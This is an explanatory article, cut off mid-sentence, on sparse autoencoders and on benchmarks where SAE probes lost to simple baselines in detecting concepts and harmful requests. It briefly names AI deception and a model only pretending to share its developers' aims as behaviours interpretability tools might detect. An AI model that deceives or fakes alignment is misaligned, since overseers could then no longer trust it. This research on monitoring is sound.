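# Benchmarks on which sparse autoencoders lost to simple baselines

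## What a sparse autoencoder is and how it is compared with a simple method

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide, shallow neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. As the language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each word. The SAE rewrites that list as a sum of a few parts from a dictionary of many thousands, and people can often name the parts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) note in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that early work on small models found parts that respond to DNA sequences and parts that respond to legal terminology. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it.

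SAEs take a lot of compute to train, and researchers hoped to use them for tasks such as detecting and fixing a model's false statements or preventing deception by AI agents. Until late 2024, most researchers evaluated SAEs by measuring properties of the SAE itself. Since then, several groups have tested SAEs on practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests or steering a model's answers toward a topic, and compared them with simple methods on the same tasks. The simple method has usually won. Judging or running these tests takes some vocabulary and a little linear algebra.

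### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers that a layer computes for a token are its activations, and together they form a vector. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, one such vector per token, called the residual stream, runs through the whole stack. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines the residual stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Layers pass information to later layers only through this stream, so most of the tests attach their SAEs there. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that several of the tests use, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token.

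It would be convenient if each of those numbers stood for one thing. They mostly do not. Even among neurons, the units inside a layer where one would have the best hope of it, many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so it gives each feature a direction in the activation space and lets the directions overlap. (The field has no agreed definition of "feature". Gurnee and colleagues mean a property of the input that most humans would recognise.) The overlap causes interference between features, but as long as only a few are present at once the interference stays tolerable. As a formula, the hypothesis is

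$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where $x$ is the activation vector with its $n$ numbers, each $f_j$ is the direction of one feature, $m$ is the number of features and is much larger than $n$, and $a_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is present. Most of the $a_j$ are zero for any given token. In the residual stream there is not even a reason for the directions to line up with single entries of the vector, so reading the entries one at a time tells a researcher very little.

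### The autoencoder

Suppose the hypothesis is right. Nobody knows the directions $f_j$ or the amounts $a_j$, and an SAE is an attempt to recover both from the activations alone, without labels. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original vector. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write them as

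$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned constant vectors, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. The list $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, where $M$, the width of the SAE, is far larger than $n$. Each entry belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. Lieberum and colleagues chose that word to distinguish these learned units from the features that the language model is hypothesized to have. The earlier literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that the two match, when that is the question being tested.

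Multiplying out the decoder gives the sum that the SAE was meant to find:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$, is its direction. So every latent has two sets of $n$ weights. Its row in the encoder decides when it fires, and its column in the decoder decides what it contributes to the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the encoder half as a set of linear classifiers whose labels nobody knows yet, and they take the decoder directions as the better picture of the features. (They write $x$ as a row, so their decoder rows are the columns here.) The distinction matters in practice, because a test of detection uses the encoder and a test of steering uses the decoder.

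Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small, averaged over billions of tokens. For the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind released for the Gemma 2 models and which most of the tests use, the loss is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the number of nonzero latents multiplied by the constant $\lambda$. The SAE's L0 is the average number of nonzero latents per token, measured over many tokens, so a low L0 means high sparsity. With a fixed width and training method, a sparser SAE normally reconstructs activations less accurately.

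Older SAEs had a different penalty, the sum of the latents' activations, known as L1. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic form as L1 paired with a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. L1 is easy to optimise because it changes smoothly as an activation shrinks, but it penalises the strength of activations as well as their number, which pushes them below their proper size. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights to match also lowers the penalty, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Developers prevent this by holding every $d_i$ to length 1.

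Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass unchanged and values below it become zero. A latent's raw value may be high when its feature is present and still slightly positive when the feature is absent. A ReLU lets the slightly positive values through, and lowering all the raw values to remove them makes the true activations too small. A threshold removes them without shrinking the true activations. A count of active latents gives no gradient for training to follow, so they estimate one from the raw values close to each threshold. Another design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest values for each token.

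The Gemma Scope SAEs range from about 16,000 to about 1 million latents. Lieberum and colleagues trained each on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the whole project took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Google has since published a second set, Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Most of the results against baselines come from the first set.

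### Probes and AUROC

The usual rival to an SAE in a detection task is the dense linear probe, a linear classifier that uses the full activation vector. Someone collects labelled examples, say prompts marked harmful or harmless, runs the language model on them and stores the activations. Training then finds a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$$

is close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones. The dot product $w \cdot x$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is ordinary logistic regression. For Gemma 2 2B it means fitting 2,305 numbers, against about 75 million in the narrowest Gemma Scope SAE for that model's residual stream.

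A still simpler baseline, difference-in-means, needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation on the positive examples, subtracts the average on the negative ones, and uses the resulting direction as $w$.

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier restricted to $k$ inputs. Gurnee and colleagues used such probes to find individual neurons, and SAE researchers took them over with latents in place of neurons. Choosing the $k$ inputs is the awkward part. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million possible pairs, and the number explodes from there. The common shortcut, which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also take, is to score each latent by its mean difference:

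$$s_i = \left|\ \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{x \in T_1} f_i(x)\ -\ \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{x \in T_0} f_i(x)\ \right|$$

where $T_1$ is the set of positive training examples, $T_0$ the set of negative ones, and $|T_1|$ and $|T_0|$ their sizes. The $k$ latents with the highest scores go into a logistic regression. This ranks latents one at a time, so it can pick several that fire on the same examples and pass over one that would have filled a gap. The alternative is a regression on all the latents with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, followed by a fresh fit on the survivors. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried both, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote up that work in March 2025, found that the two gave similar results.

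The value of $k$ varies a good deal between studies. Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on $k = 1$, where the probe uses a single latent and that latent's label is the whole explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues use $k = 16$ for a probe that a person can still read and $k = 128$ for performance. A result for one value of $k$ is weak evidence about another.

To score a detector, most of the tests use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plain meaning: draw one positive and one negative example at random, and AUROC is the chance that the detector gives the positive one the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.0. For a detector that only fires or stays silent, with hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $a$, a positive example beats a negative one with probability $h(1-a)$, and the two tie with probability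 $ha + (1-h)(1-a)$. Adding half of the ties to the wins gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + h - a}{2}$$

AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but anyone who deploys a detector has to pick a threshold.

### Two ways of steering

Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. The simplest edit adds a fixed direction to the activation of each token:

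$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha w$$

The vector $w$ can be a difference-in-means direction, the weight vector of a probe or the decoder direction $d_i$ of a latent, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scales each vector to length 1 and sets $\alpha$ to the direction's largest activation on a set of texts, multiplied by a number called the steering factor. Too small a factor has no visible effect, and in the paper's tests, larger factors steadily reduced how well the answers followed the user's instruction.

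Clamping is particular to SAEs. One runs the encoder, overwrites the activation of latent $i$ with a chosen value $\alpha$, and runs the decoder on the edited list. The reconstruction is never exact, so the method first stores the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and adds it back at the end, which leaves untouched whatever the SAE failed to capture. Jørgensen and Hansen credit this procedure to Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Since the decoder is linear, everything except latent $i$ cancels and the whole procedure reduces to

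$$x \leftarrow x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

Clamping therefore moves the activation along the same direction as addition, but by an amount that depends on the token. With $\alpha = 10$, clamping moves the activation by 10 on a token where the latent is inactive and by 7 on a token where it already has a value of 3. Addition moves it by 10 on both. When two steering studies have conflicting results, the cause is more likely to be which latent they used and how they set $\alpha$ than the difference between these formulas, although that difference matters more where the latent is already strongly active.

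### From proxy metrics to downstream tasks

There is no list of the features that a language model really uses, so researchers could not judge an SAE in the ideal way, by checking its latents against that list. They instead used proxy metrics, scores of the SAE itself that stand in for usefulness. The obvious candidates were the two quantities that training already optimises.

Sparsity is L0. Reconstruction has several measures. The fraction of variance unexplained is the SAE's mean squared error divided by the error of a constant guess, the average activation. A second kind of measure puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ inside the running language model and records how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Karvonen and colleagues express this as loss recovered:

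$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

where $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $H_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero. A score of 1 means that the splice did no damage. The usual picture in a paper on a new SAE design is a curve of reconstruction against L0, and a better design moves the curve.

Researchers also try to measure at scale whether people can understand the latents, using a method called auto-interpretation. A language model gets text passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of what they have in common. It then gets new passages, some of which make the latent fire, and predicts from the description alone which ones do. In SAEBench, the score is the accuracy of those predictions. Smith and colleagues instead had the model estimate how strongly the latent fires on each passage, and used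 the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values as the score.

These metrics are popular more because they take little compute and apply to any SAE than because of evidence that they track usefulness. When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope in 2024, they noted that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. Korznikov and colleagues have since added to the doubts by showing that SAEs with parts frozen at random values still get scores close to those of fully trained ones.

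Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that an SAE which really improves our understanding of a model should also improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake. Smith and colleagues reasoned similarly. Their long-term goals were ambitious, such as finding out whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and did not require a perfect list of true features. But if SAEs are ever going to help with those goals, they should make something new possible now. This is the reason for using a downstream task, which Smith and colleagues describe as "a task that can be described without making any reference to interpretability". Detecting harmful requests is such a task, but finding clean latents is not.

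The researchers wanted a task that was objectively measurable, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might plausibly have an edge. A dense probe fits its weights directly to the labels, so nobody would expect an SAE to beat it on plentiful data of a familiar kind. They hoped SAEs would do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ in kind from the training data. A probe with thousands of free weights can pick up incidental patterns in its training examples, while one built on a few meaningful latents should be less able to do so.

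Smith and colleagues also set their criteria for success beforehand. Beating the baseline would be best, but coming close in a clearly different way would also count. A failure would at least provide a test for future SAEs. They acknowledge that a single outcome proves little, since a success may be cherry-picked and a failure may come from a task that happens to suit SAEs badly.

A more basic objection is that any task with labels assumes somebody already knows which concept to look for, whereas much of the appeal of an unsupervised method is that it might show researchers something they had not thought of. I do not think this excuses the losses of SAEs as detectors or steering tools, since people proposed them for those jobs, but it does limit how much a loss on a labelled task counts against using them for discovery.

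### What a comparison has to settle

Even on the same task, the result depends partly on how the experimenter uses labels. An SAE learns its dictionary without them, but someone still has to choose which latent represents a concept such as "harmful request". Wu and colleagues tested two ways of choosing. In one, they relied on existing descriptions of the latents from auto-interpretation. In the other, they picked the latent with the highest AUROC on the same 144 labelled examples per concept that the supervised methods used. The first approach tests the descriptions along with the SAE, so a poor score may be due to a poor description. The second avoids that problem, but it uses labels, which somewhat weakens the claim that SAEs work without supervision.

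Tuning also affects the comparison, because a method tried with more settings will look better. A probe's settings include the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the layer and token whose activation it reads. An SAE's include width, L0 and $k$. Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone who tests a new SAE method to train several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, because many scores change with sparsity and a single SAE may happen to have a favourable L0. Gemma Scope alone contains more than 2,000 SAEs, so an experimenter who tries many of them and reports the best test score will eventually find one that wins by chance.

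The remedy is to choose settings on one set of data and report results on another. Wu and colleagues split their test instructions in half, chose the steering factor for each concept on one half and scored it on the other. Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods the same way. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best score on validation data and recorded its test score, then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the candidates. The change in test score is what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available. Selecting on validation data works only if they resemble the test data. Where they did not, Kantamneni and colleagues instead compared one fixed SAE probe with logistic regression.

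The choice of examples matters at least as much. Gurnee and colleagues give the case of a probe for politicians. If the data contain only the names of politicians and of other people, the probe may be detecting political content in general. If the negative examples are random words, it may be detecting people. Wu and colleagues addressed this in AxBench with hard negatives, which are texts that use a word related to the concept in another of its senses. The proportion of positive examples also matters, because a balanced test set overstates how well a detector will perform when its target is rare.

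### An invented example

In a made-up example, a test set has 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones. Of the harmful prompts, 50 ask for help with weapons, 30 with fraud and 20 with stalking. The SAE has a latent that fires on all the weapons prompts and on 5 harmless ones. Used alone, as a 1-sparse probe, this latent has a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so its AUROC is (1 + 0.50 − 0.05)/2 = 0.725. Counting pairs gives the same answer. Of the 10,000 ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one, the harmful prompt scores higher in 4,750 and the two tie in 5,000. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (4,750 + 2,500)/10,000 = 0.725.

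Another latent fires on all the fraud prompts and on 5 different harmless ones. If latents score 1 when they fire and 0 otherwise, and the training data look like the test data, the weapons latent has a mean difference of 0.45 and the fraud latent 0.25, so the selection rule picks the weapons latent first. A probe that flags a prompt when either latent fires catches 80 harmful prompts with 10 false alarms, which raises its AUROC to 0.85. Increasing $k$ further doesn't raise the AUROC, because the SAE has no latent for stalking. A dense probe only needs a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. If it catches 95 of the harmful prompts and raises 4 false alarms, its AUROC is 0.955.

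Now suppose that someone runs the same detectors on 10,000 prompts of which only 100 are harmful, in the same proportions.

| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC | Hits in 10,000 prompts | False alarms in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons latent | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.725 | 50 | 495 |
| Weapons or fraud latent | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 80 | 990 |
| Dense probe | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.955 | 95 | 396 |

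The AUROC column would be the same as before, but a person reading the alarms would find that about one in five from the dense probe is real, compared with one in eleven from the weapons latent and one in thirteen from the weapons and fraud latents together. Adding the fraud latent improved the AUROC but slightly lowered the share of alarms that were real.

The scores also depend on the mix of harmful prompts. If 20 were about weapons, 30 about fraud and 50 about stalking, the pair of latents would catch only half of them, and its AUROC would fall to 0.70. The dense probe would keep its AUROC of 0.955 only if it caught all three kinds equally well, which depends on whether its training examples included enough stalking prompts.

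## Detecting concepts from labelled examples on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues (ICML 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 detection tasks. They expected the SAE probes to lose when clean labels were plentiful, because an SAE loses information when it describes an activation of about 3,500 numbers with roughly 100 active latents. They looked for an advantage in settings where a dense probe is hard to train: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

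### The datasets and the classifiers

Each dataset consists of texts labelled with the answer to a yes-or-no question. Some questions are close to a keyword search, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Others require factual knowledge, such as whether a named athlete played basketball. A few would be hard for most people, such as whether a newspaper ran a given headline on its front page. The collection also covers spam, hate speech, news topics and text written by ChatGPT. Prompts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long. Test sets have at least 100 examples each and 1,945 on average.

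Kantamneni and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on every prompt and stored the residual stream at layer 20, where the baselines did best. They kept only the last token's activation, since by then the model has read the whole prompt. Five kinds of baseline worked on these activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights
- logistic regression on the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most
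- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a prompt by the training examples closest to it
- XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers

The researchers tried ten settings for each baseline and scored them in a way that depended on how much data they had. With more than 128 examples, they held back a fifth as validation data. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation, training on five sixths of the data, scoring on the remaining sixth and rotating. With 4 to 12, they held out two examples at a time, and with 2 or 3 they could only use the training score. Logistic regression, the simplest of the five baselines, most often did best on test data.

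For the SAE probes, the team took the $k$ latents with the largest mean difference between the classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights to exactly zero. The choice of penalty is probably not important, since *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found no difference in performance when varying it. The choice of SAE mattered more. In a preliminary run over all the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20, a higher L0 and a larger $k$ gave better probes, while width hardly mattered. The team therefore kept the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents) and used 16 and 128 latents from each, which makes six SAE probes per dataset. They based this choice on test scores and acknowledged a slight leak of test data. The leak can only have favoured the SAEs, so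 it does not explain why they lost.

### The ensemble test

Kantamneni and colleagues call their main comparison, with and without SAE probes among the candidates, the "quiver of arrows", each method being an arrow. For one dataset it goes like this:

1. Train the five baselines and give each its best setting by validation score.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUROC and record its AUROC on the test set.
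3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates and pick again, still by validation AUROC. Record the test AUROC of the new choice.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

If $p^*(P)$ is the method in a set $P$ with the best validation score, and $S$ is the set of SAE probes, the result is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{test}\big(p^*(P \cup S)\big) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{test}\big(p^*(P)\big)$$

averaged over datasets. When the practitioner would have stuck with a baseline anyway, $\Delta$ is zero.

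Some invented numbers show how this differs from a head-to-head score.

| Dataset | Baseline, validation | Baseline, test | SAE probe, validation | SAE probe, test | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | +0.03 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0 |

The SAE probe has the higher test score on two of the three datasets. But someone who has only the validation scores would use it on A and B and lose 0.003 on average. The win on C doesn't help, because no score available before the test predicted it. Average scores can also understate a method's usefulness. A method that is bad at most tasks and excellent at a few would have a poor average, but it would still be useful if the validation data showed which few. The ensemble test would measure that benefit.

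A $\Delta$ of zero shows that SAE probes add nothing, but not whether they are much worse than the baselines or just as good, since a second copy of logistic regression would also get zero. Adding six candidates at once also gives six more chances to pick one that did well on validation data by luck, which Kantamneni and colleagues recognise as a possible disadvantage for SAEs. They checked by comparing the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probes were still behind on average in every condition.

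With 1,024 balanced training examples, or fewer if the dataset was too small, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. The average test score was slightly lower when SAE probes were among the methods to choose from.

### Few examples and unbalanced classes

Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples over 20 values between 2 and 1,024, kept the test set fixed, and found that having SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score at any of these sizes. They were testing the idea that an SAE probe, limited to a few meaningful latents, should be more likely than a dense probe to settle on the right answer when labels are scarce. With 20 labelled prompts and 3,500 weights, a great many dense probes fit the training data perfectly, and most of them have learned something irrelevant.

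At the smallest training sizes, the procedure mostly picked an SAE probe because many methods reached a perfect validation score on a handful of examples and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE. Results at these sizes therefore test the SAE probe as a default choice. If it were the better default for someone with five or ten examples, the average should have risen there.

SAE probes might also help when classes are unbalanced. Rare behaviours have few positive examples, and a latent that already represents the behaviour would not need many. The researchers varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in 19 steps and gave the test set the same mix. Validation scores favoured SAE probes more often at the extremes, but the average again did not improve.

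Truly rare behaviours make up far less than 5% of examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or a much larger set (1,750 emails for spam detection, 340 examples for a test of honesty). For the five best probes, using all the negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The probes tested included SAE probes, but these averages don't separate them from the rest, so they don't show whether an SAE helps with so few positives. Anyone designing such a test should still note that a baseline trained on equally few positives and negatives is weaker than it needs to be when many more negatives are available.

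### Wrong labels

A probe built on a few SAE latents might be less affected by wrong training labels than a dense probe, which can adjust its many weights to fit them. For example, if the task is to spot ungrammatical sentences and the SAE has a latent for bad grammar, the SAE probe may have to rely on that latent even when some labels are wrong. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, in 11 steps, and evaluated the probes on clean labels.

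Because the validation data also contained flipped labels, the researchers dropped the ensemble test and compared logistic regression with one fixed SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the SAE with about 16,000. The SAE probe was no better on average, and it did worse as the share of flipped labels grew. It still had the higher test score on many individual datasets.

### Shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would hold up better on out-of-distribution data, as Smith and colleagues did with harmful requests. They used eight shifted datasets. Two came from GLUE-X, a published set of harder variants of standard language tests. For three others, the probe had to find a phrase in a sentence, and they changed the sentence's language. The last three were about historical figures, and they altered the names or replaced the people with cartoon characters. They trained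 the probes on 1,024 ordinary examples and tested them on 300 shifted ones.

The team again compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe, and logistic regression generalised better. They chose an SAE with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114 because Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, has descriptions of its latents. In their own search, a higher L0 had given better probes, so this choice may explain some of the gap.

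They then tested whether the SAE probes failed because the probes used latents that only happened to correlate with the answer in the training data. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank the top eight latents on three of the tasks by relevance, based on the latents' descriptions, and rebuilt the probes with only the most relevant ones. Going from eight latents to one raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 on "living room" and by 0.052 on the entailment task, but it made the probe for picking out politicians worse. These gains are small next to the drop from ordinary to shifted data, so irrelevant latents are not the main cause.

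The problem seems to be the latents themselves. The top latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French. When tested on the phrase in 15 languages, it was most active on the English and not active at all on the French. So the latent represented the English phrase rather than the concept, although its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", doesn't mention this limitation. In the same table, a latent for laboratory equipment, which o1 had ranked last, got 0.65 on the French sentences. Both are poor detectors, and with only 300 test examples, the difference between them is not meaningful.

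### Classifying a whole prompt

All of these probes read the last token. A request for help with a pathogen may come early in a prompt and be followed by two paragraphs on formatting, so a detector might do better by using every token. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024). They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons, then tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set labelled "human". The models were an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet. Adding extra biology text to the SAEs' training data improved the results on every test set except the human one.

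Bricken and colleagues max-pooled the latents, taking each one's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, and did the same with each number of the raw activation as a baseline. On the synthetic sets, the latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better. On the human set, reading only the last token worked better than max-pooling, and with Claude 3 Sonnet the raw activations did slightly better than the latents. Max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and they suspected that the classifier overfitted to the synthetic text. The human set is probably closer to what a deployed detector would see, which makes the gain on the synthetic sets less impressive. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

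One of their numbers conflicts with the living-room result. On a synthetic set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. This is a single dataset without error margins, and the SAE's training data also differed, since nine tenths of it was biology text. Neither study tested both SAEs on the same shifted data, so the conflict is unresolved.

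Kantamneni and colleagues thought that max-pooling had made the baseline weak. For a latent it is sensible: most latents are silent on most tokens, so the maximum records whether the concept came up anywhere. A single number of the residual stream mixes many features, and its maximum over a few hundred tokens records nothing in particular. They replaced it with a probe that learns where to look. It has two weight vectors, $q$ and $v$, and its score for a prompt with token activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is

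$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(q \cdot x_s)}$$

The vector $v$ acts on each token as an ordinary probe would. The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, through weights $a_t$ that add up to 1. This is called an attention probe, after the mechanism by which transformers move information between tokens. It still has only about 7,000 parameters. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that this kind of pooling might improve both sides of the comparison.

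| SAE probes read | Baselines read | Datasets won by an SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| the last token | the last token | 2.2% |
| each latent's maximum over the prompt | the last token | 19.6% |
| either, chosen on validation data | the last token or all tokens through attention, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The middle row, where SAEs appear to do well, compares an SAE detector that reads the whole prompt with a baseline that reads a single token. More than half of the SAE wins disappeared once the baselines could also read the whole prompt. These percentages come from small counts. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60 datasets, but their results table has 46 rows, and the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The evidence that a better baseline removed most of the advantage therefore rests on about five datasets where SAEs no longer won.

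The best method varies by task, though it is seldom an SAE probe. On recognising places in Manhattan, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.805 for the best SAE probe and 0.780 for logistic regression on the last token. On medical abstracts about digestive diseases, the best SAE probe scored highest at 0.686, followed by the attention probe at 0.655 and logistic regression on the last token at 0.618.

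Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also found that SAE probes beat baselines, in their case on safety-related data, but those baselines read only the last token. Their probes used every latent of the SAE, max-pooled and converted to yes-or-no values. When Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their own whole-prompt experiment with yes-or-no latents, the SAE probes got worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions against explaining the disagreement by pooling alone, because the two studies also differ in the latents selected, the classifier and the baseline. A matched study would fix the model, layer, data split and tuning budget, then vary pooling and latent selection one at a time. Until someone does that, the attention-probe result is the better guide, because both the SAE probes and the baseline could use the whole prompt.

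### How a hopeful first result turned negative

A few months before the paper, its two lead authors published first results in a post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" The post covered just over 60 datasets and followed a two-week research sprint. Across datasets and training sizes, SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, an SAE probe could win on more than 40% of the datasets, and with more flipped it won on over 60%. They called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but the post now opens with a correction that withdraws this conclusion.

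Weak baselines don't explain the few-example result. The post chose the best of its five baselines by test score, which makes them look stronger than a practitioner could manage. However, it also chose its SAE by how often that SAE beat the baselines on test data, and it counted wins, whereas the paper measured the change in score. The post mentions that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses at small training sizes. A 35% win rate is useful only to someone who can tell in advance which cases the SAE probe will win. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh report that when they selected by validation score on some very noisy datasets, they could not reliably pick the better of the SAE probe and the baseline. They concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance.

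The attention probe, a stronger baseline, changed the result for whole prompts. Latents had also revealed flaws in the datasets, but plain logistic regression could find them too when the researchers tried it.

The reversal on wrong labels is harder to explain. The post and the paper both used logistic regression as the baseline, but the post used 100 latents from the widest SAE and counted wins, while the paper used 128 latents from the narrowest one and averaged the scores. Kantamneni and colleagues do not report which difference mattered. As the share of flipped labels approaches half, the labels carry almost no information, so a win there may mean little. This is the least settled of the four conditions and the one most worth testing again.

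### Other models, newer SAEs and objections

The team repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs trained by other researchers. They again found no gain from SAE probes with plentiful data, few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, though a few datasets favoured the SAE more clearly than any had on Gemma. The Llama SAE had an L0 of 55, against 408 for the narrowest one they used on Gemma, and SAEs with a low L0 had produced weaker probes in their first search. They did not repeat the shifted-data test on Llama.

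Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using Gemma 2 2B SAEs from the SAEBench project. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was smaller than the spread between datasets and not statistically significant. Reconstruction at a given sparsity, the proxy metric, had improved across these designs, but the task score hardly changed. The *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a Python package made from the paper's code, runs the same tasks on any SAE that loads in the SAELens library, and SAEBench has since included a version of the test.

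A reader of the second post by Subhash and Josh objected that even a perfect SAE, with one latent for every feature and no reconstruction error, might lose to the baselines. The model may not represent the concept as a single direction at layer 20, or at any layer, or the concept may consist of more small features than $k$ latents can cover. A dense baseline can still predict the label in both cases by combining many weakly related features. The reader suggested adding every method at a range of layers to the candidates. Someone replied that using one layer did favour the baselines somewhat, but doubted that it would make a big difference.

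The paper's own data give some support to the point about $k$, since the score kept rising on almost all datasets as the probe got more latents. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who built on this work, read it as showing that the gains taper off only at around 512 latents, and they used 1,024. The limit of 128 therefore lowered the SAE probes' scores somewhat, though nobody has shown that they would win without it.

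Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a related argument that sparse probing experiments do not test whether SAEs split activations into parts that people understand. Even if an SAE did this perfectly, he would not expect sparse probes to generalise much better than dense ones. Kantamneni and colleagues allow for this possibility and suggest tests on small models whose true features are known, such as ones trained on board games. The objection does little to defend SAE probes as detectors, because if a perfect SAE would not beat a dense probe, there is even less reason to expect existing SAEs to.

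Others have tried to close the gap by changing the SAE. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, take a finished SAE and train it further on labelled examples, with the loss

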